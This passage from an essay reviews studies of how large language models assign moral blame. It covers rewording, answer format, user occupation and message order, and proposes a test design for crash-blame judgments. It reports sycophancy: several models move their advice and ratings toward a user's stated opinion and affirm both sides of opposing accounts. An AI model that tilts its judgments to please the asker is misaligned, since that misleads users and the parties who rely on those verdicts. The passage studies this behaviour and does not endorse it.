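van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tried to change the telling of a story without changing its facts. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault.

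Trivial edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, changed 7.5 percent of verdicts. That is no more than chance would explain, since three runs on the unedited text disagreed for 8.3 percent of posts. Changing the point of view altered 24.3 percent of verdicts.

"Point of view" is a slightly misleading name for this change, because one of the two rewrites kept the original first person and replaced the forum's slang with plain language and the question "Am I at fault?" That rewrite changed 21.3 percent of verdicts, while the third-person rewrite changed 27.3 percent. Much of the effect may therefore come from removing signs that the story came from a particular forum, where commenters usually side with the person posting.

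The models' verdicts on posts flipped 2.7 times as often when the first verdict blamed everyone or no one as when it blamed one side. Joint failures are likely to fall into this less stable group because more than one party has done something wrong. Fifty-eight percent of the flips changed whether the narrator was judged to be at fault at all.

Other rewrites added a remark meant to shift the blame. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models initially blamed no one, but all three blamed him when his closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Across all posts, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. Adding that other people thought the narrator was wrong raised it by 4.3 points, though other people's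 opinions are arguably evidence.

### The form of the answer

In a second experiment, van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed how the models had to answer, using 1,200 of the original and rewritten texts. In one arrangement, the models gave a verdict and then an explanation. In another, they explained first. In the third, they received the same instructions in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. Verdicts from the three arrangements agreed only 67.6 percent of the time.

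The paper describes answer format as the largest source of instability, but the two experiments used different mixes of cases. The 1,200 texts were split equally among four verdicts, while in the full collection more than half blamed the other party, the most stable verdict. Some of the disagreement would also have occurred if the models had answered the same prompt twice. The figure therefore probably overstates how much format matters for everyday disputes, but it may be a fair guide for joint failures, which are closer to the difficult cases.

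Models that reason at length before answering were not much steadier. Four of them, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts on the same sample.

The largest change came from giving no instructions. With a fixed list of verdicts, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2 percent of cases. When they received only the story, this fell to 9.2 percent, and in 21 percent of cases they gave no verdict. They mostly offered sympathy and practical advice instead. Another model sorted these free-form replies into categories, an uncertain process. Two people who checked a sample agreed on the exact category only 66.1 percent of the time, but on whether the reply blamed the narrator 88.7 percent of the time.

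An operator who describes a crash to a chatbot might therefore hear little criticism, while an insurer who gives the same model the same description and a list of verdicts to choose from might be told that the operator was at fault.

The Delft thesis also shows how much the verdict depends on whether a model has to name one culprit. In private trips, GPT-4o named the driver as most responsible every time. But when it rated all six levels of the road system, it gave the level that covers the driver only 36 percent of the points on average. DeepSeek-V3 gave that level 31 percent, and an equal split would be 17 percent. One could accurately report either that GPT-4o always blames the driver in private trips or that it places almost two thirds of the responsibility elsewhere.

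### The asker's opinion and occupation

Sycophancy could affect blame if the user makes clear who they think was wrong. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) tested for sycophancy in 48,000 simulated conversations about 200 moral dilemmas, using GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two versions of Gemini. The simulated user asked whether to do something, gave one reason for it and one against, and in some versions began by saying which option they preferred. Another model scored the final advice from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do).

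When users stated a preference, the advice of GPT and the Gemini models moved toward it by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, or 2 to 6.5 percent of the scale. Claude's advice did not change significantly. Relevant new facts had a much larger effect, moving advice on everyday dilemmas by up to 0.66 points, while remarks about the weather had none. The newer models therefore usually distinguished relevant information from irrelevant remarks, even if some of them leaned toward the user's preference.

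More worryingly, when the user gave the two reasons in separate messages, all four models gave more weight to the second. Reversing the order flipped the recommendation between acting and not acting in up to 22 percent of cases. When both reasons came in the same message, their order made no significant difference.

These conversations were about what to do next, whereas blame concerns something that has already happened. Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues (2026), in *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, came closer by asking three GPT-5.4 models to rate the conduct of people in 25 ambiguous stories from −5 (not acceptable) to 5 (acceptable). In some prompts, the user first gave an opinion and a rating. If B is the model's average rating without the user's opinion, I its average rating with it, and T the user's own rating, the movement toward the user is:

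ψ = |B − T| − |I − T|

If a model rates an action 1 without seeing an opinion and −1 after the user has rated it −2, its distance from the user's rating falls from 3 to 1, so ψ is 2. Negative opinions moved the models toward the user most consistently, while strongly positive ones had little effect or moved the models away. A user who condemns someone may therefore influence the verdict more than one who makes excuses for them. But each opinion came with a number, and the number itself may have caused part of the shift. Testing the models with an unrelated number as well would help separate the two effects.

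A user's occupation can change a model's moral ratings even when the user expresses no opinion. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, ran 12,000 conversations in which the user mentioned one of 20 occupations and discussed the work in neutral terms. The model then rated how wrong one of ten acts was, from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 mini's average rating for breaking the law differed by as much as 36.2 points between occupations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's by as much as 21.7. Ratings of lawbreaking tended to be harsh when the user was a debt collector or repossession agent, and lenient when the user was a community organizer.

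Among the ten acts, failing in one's duty is the most relevant to a safety driver or a nurse. Occupation accounted for 34 percent of the variation in GPT-4.1 mini's ratings of that act and 37 percent in Gemini's. Like Cohen's d, such percentages can make a small effect look large when a model's answers are tightly clustered. Both models were small and answered without extended reasoning, and they rated types of act, not a person's fault in a particular event. The study also had no version without an occupation, because in pilot tests the models guessed one when none was given.

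### An operator and a manufacturer describe the same crash

None of these studies gave a model both an operator's and a manufacturer's account of a crash, so what follows is an inference. Suppose an automated car warns its safety operator one second before it hits a cyclist, and the operator is looking away. The operator asks a model about the crash and blames the manufacturer. An engineer at the manufacturer gives the same facts but blames the operator.

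If an asker's stated opinion affects blame as much as it affected advice in the study by Tennant and colleagues, the most susceptible model's blame ratings would shift by about 6.5 points on a 100-point scale in either direction. The operator's blame could then differ by about 13 points between two conversations in which the askers state opposite opinions. That is close to the smaller gaps Awad and colleagues found between people's ratings of a human driver and a machine when both had erred. Someone who saw only one of the conversations could easily mistake the effect of the asker's opinion for the model's view about people and machines.

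The difference could be larger if each party also tells the story from their own side. Cheng and colleagues, cited by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, found that models given opposing versions of the forum's disputes affirmed both sides in nearly half of them. If a lawyer pasted the two accounts into one conversation as separate messages, the answer might also depend on which came last.

Some of these differences would be justified if one account left out an important fact, such as the late warning. The model's judgment is unstable only if its verdict changes between accounts that contain the same relevant facts.

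### People are swayed by wording too

People's judgments also depend on how a story is told. In the bank theft experiments, participants blamed the user less when the vignette described the AI as two components, although his conduct was the same. Most of the studies in this section didn't test people, so they can't show that models' judgments are less stable than people's.

Studies comparing people and models suggest that they respond to different changes. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) altered a few words or letters in 30 moral scenarios to change their meaning. In one, a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", which became "to shave him". On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82.

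Across the 30 scenarios, the new wording moved the 374 participants' average ratings by 2.20 points and the four models' by 0.42 to 1.25. Even Centaur, a model trained on about 10 million human answers from psychology experiments, moved by only 1.25. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher with the original wording, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 with the new wording.

Other researchers had used such high correlations to argue that models could replace human participants. Schröder and colleagues argue that the models relied on familiar wording and could not be trusted with new cases. They accept that models can help researchers try out materials, but want every new use checked against human answers.

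Their scenarios were designed to make models fail, and some are absurd, such as closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. The models were also old or small by 2026 standards. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, whether a patient could have known the risk affected newer models' judgments more than people's. So models are not always less sensitive to meaning than people are. But researchers can't assume that a model will respond to a new detail as people would, so models can't replace human participants in studies of blame.

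### Controls for a test of blame

A sound test of how models divide blame needs matched labels for the parties. If a question names the manufacturer along with the machine, as in two of the studies by Chu and colleagues, it should also name the driver's employer. The labels should also imply similar expertise.

Half of the prompts should mention the person first and half the machine, in both the story and the question. Each prompt should start a new session. The model should rate the parties on separate scales in one version, divide 100 points between them in another, name one culprit in a third, and answer freely in a fourth. The same facts should also be presented in separate versions told by the operator, the manufacturer and a neutral investigator.

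Combining two orders, four answer formats and three narrators gives 24 versions of one crash. Running each version in 30 separate sessions would produce 720 answers from each model. Human participants should get the same prompts, with each person reading one version. At 30 people per version, that would take 720 people, fewer than Awad and colleagues recruited for their main driving experiment.

Running the same version of a prompt several times on one model shows how much its answers vary by chance, and only larger differences between versions need explaining. If the operator gets more blame than the machine in every version, the model's verdict on that crash is probably stable. If the result reverses when the manufacturer describes the crash or when the prompt requires a single culprit, the researcher should report each result separately, because an average would not match any answer that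 users receive.
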